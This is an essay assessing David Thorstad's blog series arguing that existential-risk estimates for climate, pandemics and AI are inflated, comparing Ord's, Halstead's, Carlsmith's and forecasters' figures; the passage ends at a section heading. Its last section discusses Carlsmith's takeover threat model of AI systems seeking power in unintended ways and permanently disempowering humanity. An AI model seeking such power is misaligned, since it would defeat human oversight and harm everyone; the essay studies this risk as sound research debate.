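# David Thorstad's "Exaggerating the risks" series and the case that existential-risk estimates are inflated

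## What does the series claim, and how does it argue?

In the blog series "Exaggerating the risks", the philosopher David Thorstad argues that leading effective altruists greatly overestimate the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. His examples are climate change, power-seeking artificial intelligence and biological risk.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its early work centred on poverty and disease, but many members have since taken up longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. On that view, an existential catastrophe is about the worst thing that could happen. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Existential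 risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. Estimates of this risk help decide where a lot of money goes. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, raised its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, according to Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert in *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast.

### Thorstad and the blog

Thorstad earned a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard and in 2020 joined the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, which had ties to effective altruism. His contract required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He told Pierson and Gibert that he came to admire effective altruism's work on global health but worried about its turn to the far future, where he saw less impact and less evidence. In autumn 2023 he moved to Vanderbilt University as an assistant professor. In October 2025 he told the podcaster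 Jacob Haimes, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that he has never been a member of the movement, though he has taken many grants from its funders.

Thorstad started the blog around December 2022 as Ineffective Altruism. Within five months he had renamed it Reflective Altruism because, as he explained in *Blog update* (2023), the old name was harsher than he had intended and misled readers about how serious the posts were. He aims to use academic research to improve the effective altruism movement and the debate around it. Unusually for a critic, he shares much of the movement's philosophy. He accepts or leans towards consequentialism (the view that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes), totalism (the view that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains) and maximising expected value. Someone with those commitments cannot easily dismiss existential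 risk by saying that future people do not count, so he has to examine the risk estimates themselves.

Most of that work is on Thorstad's blog rather than in journals. He told Pierson and Gibert that this was because the people he answers had never put their arguments about climate, pandemics or AI in a form that would merit a reply in a journal. He has since found exceptions on AI.

### The estimates he disputes

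The best-known estimates of existential risk come from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six and breaks it down by source.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
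| **All natural risks above** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

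These are Ord's own best estimates, based on what he knows about each risk rather than on a model. He asks readers to treat them as orders of magnitude, says any of them could easily be three times too high or too low, and warns that the rows do not add up exactly. The figures also allow for the efforts people will probably make to protect themselves. They would have been higher if Ord had assumed that concern and spending would stay at their current level.

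If a critic showed that engineered pandemics carry a risk of one in 80, that would not prove that Ord exaggerates, because the figure is still within his margin of error.

The rows also differ greatly in size. If the risks are treated as independent, removing climate change lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the total would still be about one in six even if Thorstad were entirely right about climate. Removing AI and both kinds of pandemic as well leaves about one in 18, nearly all of it from the two catch-all rows for unforeseen and other human-made risks. The total therefore depends mostly on AI, engineered pandemics and dangers that nobody can yet describe very well.

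### The parts of the series

Part 1 appeared around December 2022, when the blog was new, and Part 13 on 29 December 2023. After the introduction, the posts through Part 13 fall into three groups.

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction |
| 2 | Ord's estimate for climate change |
| 3 | Crop failure and heat stress, from a report on climate change and longtermism by John Halstead |
| 4 | Sea level rise, tipping points and the climates of the distant past |
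| 5 | Runaway greenhouse effects, and lessons from the climate posts |
| 6–8 | Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI |
| 9–11 | A dozen reasons to doubt high estimates of biological risk |
| 12 | Estimates of biological risk by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie |
| 13 | Ord on pandemics, laboratory accidents and bioweapons |

The series has five posts on biology, four on climate and three on AI. Thorstad wrote in the May 2023 update that he did not want to give AI as much room as effective altruists had lately given it, and that he hoped to look back at older alarms that had aged badly, such as the fear of self-replicating nanotechnology. When Haimes asked for the three most exaggerated risks, Thorstad named AI, then pandemics, then climate change, which is not the order in which the series covers them. He added that climate change is very bad and well worth preventing, even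 though it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

### Start low, then test the arguments

*Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) states the series' method most clearly. Thorstad had found it hard to get effective altruists to tell him what the biological threat was supposed to be, so he began by collecting the reasons why many specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt that it is large. Those reasons justify starting from a low probability. He then asked whether the published arguments for a high probability were strong enough to overcome that starting point. He found that they were not, and concluded that the high estimates lack support. This method places the burden of proof on anyone who claims the risk is high.

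Under Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence should multiply their prior odds of a catastrophe by how many times more likely that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. To reach Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics, someone who starts at one in 100,000 needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 3,400, while someone who starts at one in 100 needs evidence that multiplies them by only 3.4. (These starting points are illustrations; Thorstad does not commit to a figure of this kind in Part 13.) The same chapter of Ord's book could therefore reasonably convince the second person but not the first.

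The starting point therefore matters a great deal, and Thorstad gives several reasons for a low one. Species are hard to kill, and many last for millions of years. Several of the supposed causes of extinction have very rarely caused one. He also thinks that effective altruists are good at conveying how large the future population might be but forget how small a probability can be. He points out that a risk can be one in ten billion, or far lower. He also cites past false alarms. He told Pierson and Gibert that people in circles close to the movement once feared that self-replicating nanobots would wipe out humanity. Extinction through nuclear war had also sounded plausible, he said, and he credited effective altruists themselves with showing that it was not.

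Ord would grant some of this, since he uses the fossil record himself to arrive at the small natural risks in his table. He and Thorstad disagree about the risks from technologies that no earlier species had, and the past survival of mammals is weak evidence either way about those. Thorstad needs another reason to start from a low probability there, and he relies partly on expert opinion and partly on a judgement of plausibility.

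He is frank about the second of these. He often repeats the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and when Pierson and Gibert asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he answered that he means implausible. Asked why effective altruists disagree, he said that "all of the disagreement is about priors", meaning the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence. He says that after an hour's conversation, both sides usually agree that there is little evidence for the large risks, but they still differ over what to believe without it, and at that point "reasons run out".

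That is a large concession. If it is right, showing that Ord's arguments are thin will satisfy readers who already found an estimate of one in 30 unbelievable, but it gives other readers no reason to move all the way to Thorstad's view. It does give them a reason to stop treating the published arguments as the source of their confidence.

Pierson supported this point with an example from history. A person in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd and could have offered almost no evidence. Pierson granted that thousands of equally strange predictions would have been false, but suggested that it might still be worth searching for the few true ones. Thorstad replied that a true prediction is hard to recognise even when somebody finds one, and that people often mistake false predictions for true ones. This reply works well against any one specific forecast.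 It has less force against broad claims, such as Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks or the claim that some technology of the coming century will prove disastrous in a way nobody has foreseen, because broad claims can come true in many ways.

Thorstad separately criticizes what he calls the regression to the inscrutable: as researchers study the more tractable risks, such as asteroids and climate change, and find them small, effective altruists shift their concern to the risks that are hardest to study. Pierson and Gibert suggested that this might be sensible, since any existential risk that exists must then come from the sources nobody can check. Thorstad agreed that any such risk must come from those sources, but denied that this justifies the shift. A reader who has checked forty-nine of a book's fifty sentences and found them true can conclude that the last one is false if they know the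 book contains an error. Otherwise, the forty-nine true sentences are a reason to trust the fiftieth. Similarly, finding that asteroids and climate change pose little risk should increase suspicion of AI only for someone who already knows that the total risk is high, while everyone else should lower their estimate of the total.

This is a good argument against someone who reached a high figure for AI by subtraction, but Ord did not. He bases his figure of one in ten on expectations about when machines will surpass people and on the difficulty of controlling them, and those reasons need a separate answer.

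### Unsupported, too high, or negligible

A critic of an estimate might mean that nobody has given good reasons for it, that the true figure is lower, or that the true figure is low enough to ignore. These are different claims. For example, a forecaster who picks a 30% chance of rain at random has no support for that figure but may still be right.

Thorstad says the estimates are unsupported. He concludes in Part 13 that Ord "does not provide sufficient support" for his figures on natural or engineered pandemics, and he had said much the same of Ord on climate. He also doesn't think that assigning a probability to a hypothesis supports it, and wrote in a forum comment that assigned probabilities are "statements in need of argument".

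He also asserts that the estimates are too high. In the post that launched the blog, *New blog*, he describes current existential risks as "substantially lower than many leading EAs [effective altruists] take them to be". He told Haimes that the risk is "a lot lower than people think". In Part 13, he calls estimates of 1.0% to 3.3% for biological catastrophe by 2100 "a bit too high", but elsewhere in the same post he calls one in 30 "astoundingly high".

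Thorstad does not give his own estimate in Part 13. Under a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named calebp complained that Thorstad called Ord's figures extreme without justifying that or offering a different estimate. Another reader, Joshua Blake, pointed out that Thorstad says his earlier posts gave the grounds for scepticism. Calebp then conceded that the post was more reasonable than it had seemed, but still wished for a starting probability, the adjustments to it and a final figure, before deciding that this was too much to ask. It may be a lot to ask of one post, but without something like it, readers can't tell whether Thorstad disagrees with Ord by a factor of five or of five thousand.

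Thorstad came closest to giving his own estimate in an April 2023 interview with EA Critiques, *Astronomical Value, Existential Risk, and Billionaire Philanthropy with David Thorstad*. According to Pierson and Gibert, he was reluctant to name a probability but said that if he had to, it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below figures like Ord's one in six. They used one in 600 for comparison. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-600 chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 13 million lives. Replying to a reader of the May 2023 update, Thorstad called even a 1% chance of extinction this century "life-alteringly frightening". He added that most plausible ways of resisting the focus on existential risk should include pushing the figure "a fair bit lower than that".

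Thorstad sometimes talks as though the risk from particular mechanisms were close to zero. When he went through possible causes of extinction with Pierson and Gibert, he answered "no" to asteroids, climate change and nuclear war and "probably no" to pandemics, and he spoke of telling colleagues "that robots aren't going to kill us all". These remarks don't imply an overall estimate, and they concern only extinction, whereas Ord's one in six also includes permanent collapse and other irreversible losses. When Pierson and Gibert asked him to defend a low figure, Thorstad chose to discuss extinction first because the wider category "gets a bit more complicated". He allowed that someone who showed the other catastrophes to be both likely and severe could still make a case for longtermism.

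## Are the estimates of climate and biological risk too high?

### Climate change

Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at one in 1,000 over the next hundred years. In *The Precipice* he looks for a way warming could permanently end civilisation, and mostly fails to find one. He thinks that even 20°C of warming, an unprecedented disaster, would leave some coastal and high regions where people could live. His main remaining worry is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which heat puts more water vapour into the air and the vapour traps more heat, until the oceans boil away. He thinks this is very unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and he allows for mechanisms nobody has thought of. The one in 1,000 is his judgement of the combined risk from these possibilities.

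To argue that the risk from climate change is much lower than estimated, Thorstad relies mainly on John Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* (2022), a book-length report written as research for *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book on longtermism. The report strengthens Thorstad's case because Halstead is a longtermist who thinks the risks from AI, biology and nuclear war are much higher than most people recognise, so a general distaste for talk of catastrophe can't explain his view of climate change.

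Halstead expects less warming than people once feared, partly because emissions will probably be lower and partly because scientists have narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. On current policy, he puts the most likely warming at about 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, with a 5% chance of 4°C. The chance of 6°C, which once seemed to be above 10%, now seems to be well below 1%. In his worst case, people burn all the fossil fuel they could recover, and the most likely warming is 7°C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5°C. He finds it hard to describe a plausible world where this happens, because it would take big advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy.

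A runaway greenhouse effect would need carbon dioxide to pass at least 3,000 parts per million, against about 415 when Halstead wrote, and he thinks there is too little recoverable fossil fuel to get there. The Earth has also been more than 17°C warmer several times without a runaway that killed all life. Changes in cloud cover are one of the three climate tipping points that concern him most. Some models suggest that at 1,200 parts per million they could add 8°C to the 5°C of warming that would already have happened, and he thinks hundreds of millions of people might die. But he can't find a plausible path to that concentration either. He built several models of the risk that climate change directly causes extinction, and struggled to get an estimate above one in 100,000 over all time from any of them.

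Defenders of a higher figure can reply that direct extinction is the wrong risk to measure. A commenter on the forum post *Climate change problem profile* found this focus odd, since essentially no serious researcher thinks direct extinction at all likely. The more plausible danger is indirect, with failed harvests leading to civil conflict that draws in other states and eventually to war between great powers.

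Halstead also modelled the indirect risk of existential catastrophe. His best guess is around one in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above one in 1,000. He finds it hard to see climate change as an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China, though he thinks it could matter more between India and its neighbours. So the reply supports Ord's number only as roughly the highest figure Halstead could produce. The reply may also count the same risk twice. Ord's estimate for nuclear war from all causes is one in 1,000 too, so nuclear war could account for his whole climate figure only if climate change contributed to every nuclear catastrophe.

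Halstead's case is weakest on how warming could lead to great-power war, which he admits almost nobody has studied. The economic models he prefers put the damage from 4°C of warming at about 5% of world output, but they leave out conflict. In the discussion under *The most important climate change uncertainty*, another forum post, its writer argued that a model that leaves out war and mass migration can't be used to estimate how likely they are, but added that this is no reason to think the risk of collapse is very high.

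Halstead's rough ceiling for the direct risk is one in 100,000. Adding his best guess for the indirect risk gives a total of about one in 50,000. This is 50 times lower than Ord's estimate, a gap much larger than the factor of three that Ord allows for error. Ord's estimate is probably too high, but how much too high depends on the indirect risk, and Halstead's figure for that is also mostly judgement.

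### Reasons for doubt about biological risk

Biological risk is a harder case for Thorstad because the feared pathogens don't exist yet. In Parts 9 to 11, he gives a dozen reasons to doubt estimates that put the risk at 1.0% to 3.3% by 2100, and he reuses several of them in Part 13.

Some of the reasons to doubt high estimates of biological risk come from history. Past pandemics killed huge numbers of people without bringing civilisation down, and scientists have confirmed only one mammal extinction from disease, that of a rat on remote Christmas Island. Public health has also improved greatly. Simple measures such as keeping people apart may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and a vaccine arrived during the pandemic.

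Thorstad also argues that biological weapons are hard to make. The Soviet Union had the most advanced programme that he knows of, and he quotes a weapons expert who concluded that in 20 years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Larks, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post, replied that the Soviets would presumably have kept their most dangerous work the most secret. That is a fair reason to treat the programme as weaker evidence of safety, but it doesn't make the programme evidence of danger.

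Thorstad also cites specialists. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect any real attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest. However, this is evidence about the most likely attack, and someone could accept all of it and still worry about the worst attack in a hundred years, which is what Ord's estimate depends on.

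### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates

Part 12 discusses one of the few published attempts to calculate the risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), which uses three methods.

In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100.

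Millett and Snyder-Beattie's next method started from a detailed official risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens. The assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe.

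Finally, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used power laws that earlier researchers had fitted to terrorism and war. In a power law, the odds fall by the same ratio each time the death toll grows tenfold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended the curves to events that kill more than five billion people, and assumed that a tenth of those would end in extinction. For war, they also assumed that biological weapons would be responsible a tenth of the time.

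| Method | Risk per year | Approximate risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | not given | 2% by 2100 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.000002% to 0.00008% | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Power law, terrorism | 0.00014% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Power law, war | 0.00005% | 1 in 20,000 |

The last column multiplies the yearly figures by 100. All the estimates except the survey's are about 240 to 20,000 times lower than Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics.

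Thorstad concludes that many of these numbers are far below those of leading effective altruists, and that even these numbers have little credible support. The second conclusion is easy to accept. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the one in 10,000 in their accident model "somewhat arbitrary", and their terrorism model extrapolates a power law from attacks with a few thousand casualties to one with five billion deaths. But this weakens the first conclusion, because if the calculations are little better than guesses, their low results are not much evidence against Ord.

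The calculations also leave out Ord's main worry, which is technology that lets many more people make advanced weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that models built on historical data fail to capture this, which they consider the main source of future risk. They used the low figures to show that prevention would be worth paying for even on conservative assumptions. An underestimate doesn't weaken that argument, but it shouldn't be treated as a best estimate.

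### Ord on natural pandemics

Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 for natural pandemics starts from the fossil record. Humanity and similar species have lasted so long that natural extinction risks can't be above about one in 1,000 per century. Ord grants that modern life has raised the risk through denser populations and more travel, and lowered it through better medicine. He thinks most of the remaining risk is that a pandemic causes civilisation to collapse everywhere and never recover.

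In Part 13 Thorstad replies that Ord names the outcome he needs to argue for but gives no argument for it. The objection is sound. The fossil record sets only an upper limit on the risk of extinction, and a limit of one in 1,000 is equally consistent with a risk of one in 10,000 and a risk of one in ten million. The record also provides no evidence about permanent collapse. The history Ord recounts is mildly reassuring about collapse, since parts of Europe lost a quarter to a half of their people to plague and recovered.

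Thorstad also says that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic would include even one existential catastrophe. Commenting on the forum copy of Thorstad's post, Steven Byrnes objected that COVID-19 is the wrong pandemic to repeat, because it killed far less than 5% of the people it infected. He suggested imagining 10,000 different natural pandemics and asking how many would kill more than half of those infected, or more than 90%, and what would happen then. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the copy, agreed that these were the right questions and understood Thorstad to be saying that Ord hadn't addressed them.

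Byrnes is right about the thought experiment against Ord's figure, and it has another flaw. Ord gives a risk per century, so each of the 10,000 runs should contain a whole century of outbreaks. But these flaws don't answer Thorstad's complaint that Ord's figure lacks a supporting argument.

### Ord on engineered pandemics

The one in 30 matters far more. Ord discusses laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes and the spread of biotechnology to more and more people.

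Ord lists known laboratory escapes and concludes that even the most secure laboratories aren't safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic like the 1918 flu "or worse". Thorstad answers that another 1918 flu would not be an existential catastrophe. The worst case modelled in the thousand-page official assessment of research on such pathogens was 80 million deaths. Ord also suggests that state weapons programmes might build a pathogen that threatens everyone in order to deter enemies. Thorstad points out that Ord gives this idea a single sentence, and that nuclear weapons already give states a more precise deterrent.

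Ord's argument about the spread of biotechnology is the most important of the three. He argues that as more people gain access to powerful techniques, one of them is more likely to want to do terrible harm. He asks what will happen once the people able to start a global pandemic include members of a murderous cult. Thorstad objects that this question isn't an argument, and that Ord needed to show that such people will soon have the means.

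Ord's example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s. He writes that it sought the destruction of humanity, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it wanted biological weapons to cause extinction. Thorstad says this is false. In another series on his blog, he argued that the cult meant to exterminate unbelievers, while its followers would survive and rebuild Japan and then the world. A forum user named JWS criticised much else in the biology posts but thought Thorstad's scrutiny of this example had succeeded.

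The correction leaves Ord with fewer examples, but he still has some. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also quote a group called the Gaia Liberation Front, which openly argued for human extinction. A cult that used a contagious disease to try to kill everyone except its own members might also be unable to keep the disease from spreading to them. Thorstad's point about means is stronger, because evidence about what a group wants cannot show what it will be able to do.

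Byrnes also objected, in a comment under Thorstad's post, that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence of that yet. He made the same point about the Soviet programme, which had only the science of its time. Grilo replied that evidence can still help, such as data on how laboratory accidents change as the technology gets cheaper. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve. He expected the risk to rise overall but still found Ord's figure ad hoc.

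This objection weakens Thorstad's starting point more than it supports Ord's conclusion. The poor record of biological attacks so far justifies a low estimate for the next few years, but it is much weaker evidence for a low estimate at the end of the century, when an attacker would have tools that no past attacker had. However, the prospect of better tools doesn't support an estimate of one in 30 any more than it supports one in 300.

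### Do most experts agree with Thorstad?

Thorstad writes that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim, and therefore demands especially strong arguments from Ord. A forum user named ClimateDoc checked the sources in Part 10 and found two papers, by seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. Thorstad wrote that he took the claim to be uncontroversial, and asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to support him. JWS then asked how Thorstad could talk about "most" experts without counting them.

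Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and spent 13 years on the biological advisory board of an EU member state. He had already written that he couldn't see the risk coming close to 1% by 2100 unless people needlessly spread dangerous agents and the laboratories that handle them. His informed view is a useful addition to the other opinions, but it isn't a measurement of the risk.

JWS also doubted that Ord speaks for most effective altruists. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, estimates in its guide *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* that the risk over the next 100 years could be as high as one in 100, less than a third of Ord's figure.

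When calebp complained that Thorstad hadn't offered a rival estimate, Thorstad pointed to Parts 9 to 11. There he gives reasons to favour a low estimate, but no specific number.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known rival estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another in a four-stage process that rewarded both accuracy and reasoning that improved others' forecasts. The institute worried that open discussion of pathogens might spread dangerous information, so it asked about pathogens in a separate survey at the beginning and end.

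The table compares the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 with Ord's estimates. His estimates cover a slightly longer period and include permanent collapse, so they should be somewhat higher.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Experts, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

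For engineered pathogens, the experts' estimate is at the edge of Ord's own margin of error, while the superforecasters' estimate is more than 300 times lower than his. In Part 11, Thorstad reported that the superforecasters had lowered their median from 0.1% to 0.01% during the tournament. JWS complained under the post that Thorstad had left out the experts, who had raised theirs from 0.7% to 1%. The omission is serious because Thorstad's argument relies on expert opinion.

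But the experts weren't independent of effective altruism. The institute found that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to comments on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction. A critic of Ord could reasonably discount the experts' 1% estimate for these reasons.

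There are also reasons to doubt the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but said that researchers have done little work on low-probability forecasts.

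### How the forecasts about AI have fared

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and superforecasters did worse than experts on the ones about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

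Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so these misses don't mean that the experts are better forecasters in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The institute also found no correlation between the accuracy of a person's short-range forecasts and their view of existential risk.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts. Over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer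 for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

Forecasters in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, were nearly right about a test of very hard mathematics. Their median forecast for the best score was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were about 20 percentage points too low on another test.

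This record is a good reason not to rely on superforecasters for the speed of AI progress. It is much weaker evidence about their 0.38% estimate for extinction through AI, because rapid progress doesn't by itself lead to extinction. It also bears indirectly on biological risk. People who put the risk from engineered pathogens at 0.01% in 2022 were expecting weaker AI than the world now has, and if AI makes biological attacks easier, some of them based that figure on a mistaken assumption.

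### Does AI help people misuse biology?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk, and that many studies were speculative or used weak methods. Models have improved a great deal since then.

The most direct later evidence is a controlled trial described in *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, a forum post on biosecurity. The researchers gave one group AI models with the safety filters switched off and another group only the internet, then asked both to complete a set of laboratory tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants finished the whole set, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, but the difference was not significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than the AI.

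Thorstad could fairly cite this trial as support for his claim that the practical barriers are high. But it doesn't prove that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished in either group that only a large effect would have shown up, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills.

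Specialists disagree about how long that barrier will last. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange pointed to scientists who used an AI model in 2025 to design new bacteria-infecting viruses, many of which worked. The interview's introduction says that the need for hands-on skill has held back attackers so far, but that this reassurance has been crumbling since 2025. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are difficult to make. She concluded that AI may change this less in the near term than many people think. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the continuing disagreement partly to the lack of any real AI-enabled attack to learn from.

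Even a much larger trial would not answer Byrnes's objection. It could measure how much one year's models help their users, but Ord's estimate of one in 30 covers a hundred years of better models, better laboratories and whatever defences people build.

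## Does the series defeat the argument from power-seeking AI?

The largest estimate in Ord's table is for AI, at one in ten, and Thorstad thinks people exaggerate this risk more than any other. In Parts 6 to 8 he answers a long report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith sets out a complete argument and puts a probability on every step, so critics can say exactly where they disagree.

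### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He argues that such systems might cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each premise's probability assumes the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the running product. The labels are Thorstad's.

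| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people become able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
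| Power-Seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and warns readers not to rely on it. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high figures for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also calls the estimate a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. The table shows his 2021 estimate, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

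### Thorstad's figures and other reviewers'

Thorstad was one of a dozen people who reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities. The table shows his figures alongside Carlsmith's and those of two other reviewers. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought the risk was much higher than Carlsmith did. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, shared Thorstad's doubts about whether AI systems would seek power.

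| Premise | Lifland | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 75% | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Power-Seeking | 90% | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| **Overall** | **30%** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **0.00002%** |

Thorstad's overall estimate is about one in five million. Garfinkel had similar doubts, but his estimate was still 20,000 times higher. Only one reviewer, who was anonymous, gave a figure anywhere near Thorstad's, at below 0.001%. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction through AI at 0.38%, though their question covered every way AI might cause it and extended to 2100.

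Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build these systems by 2070. Nearly all of the gap between their totals comes from Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been 0.7%.

Some of Carlsmith's other critics think his method makes the answer too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50%. Six steps at 50% give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the argument is about. Soares used a three-premise version and got 77%. Carlsmith replied that some claims are true only if several separate things happen. He thinks this is one of them,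 because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail to deal with it.

This objection might explain some of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates, but it doesn't explain Thorstad's. Without Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, Thorstad's other four probabilities multiply to about 4%. His total is tiny because he almost completely rejects those two premises, which would make the total tiny in a short argument too.

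Soares makes a related point that does count against Thorstad. When an early step in an argument unexpectedly comes true, people should become less sure of their reasons for doubting the later steps. Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment assumes that alignment has turned out to be hard, which he gave a one in a thousand chance, and that power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Anyone who had been that wrong about AI should be much less confident about what it would do next. Replacing only this estimate with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total to about one in 57,000.

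People's response to a disaster on that scale is also uncertain. Soares expects them to waste the warning, and notes that governments haven't even banned research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries would ban research and cooperate intensely. He points to the strong public reaction to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Carlsmith's optimism supports a lower figure for Disempowerment than Soares would give, but not one nearly as low as one in 200.

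### Power can be useful without being worth pursuing

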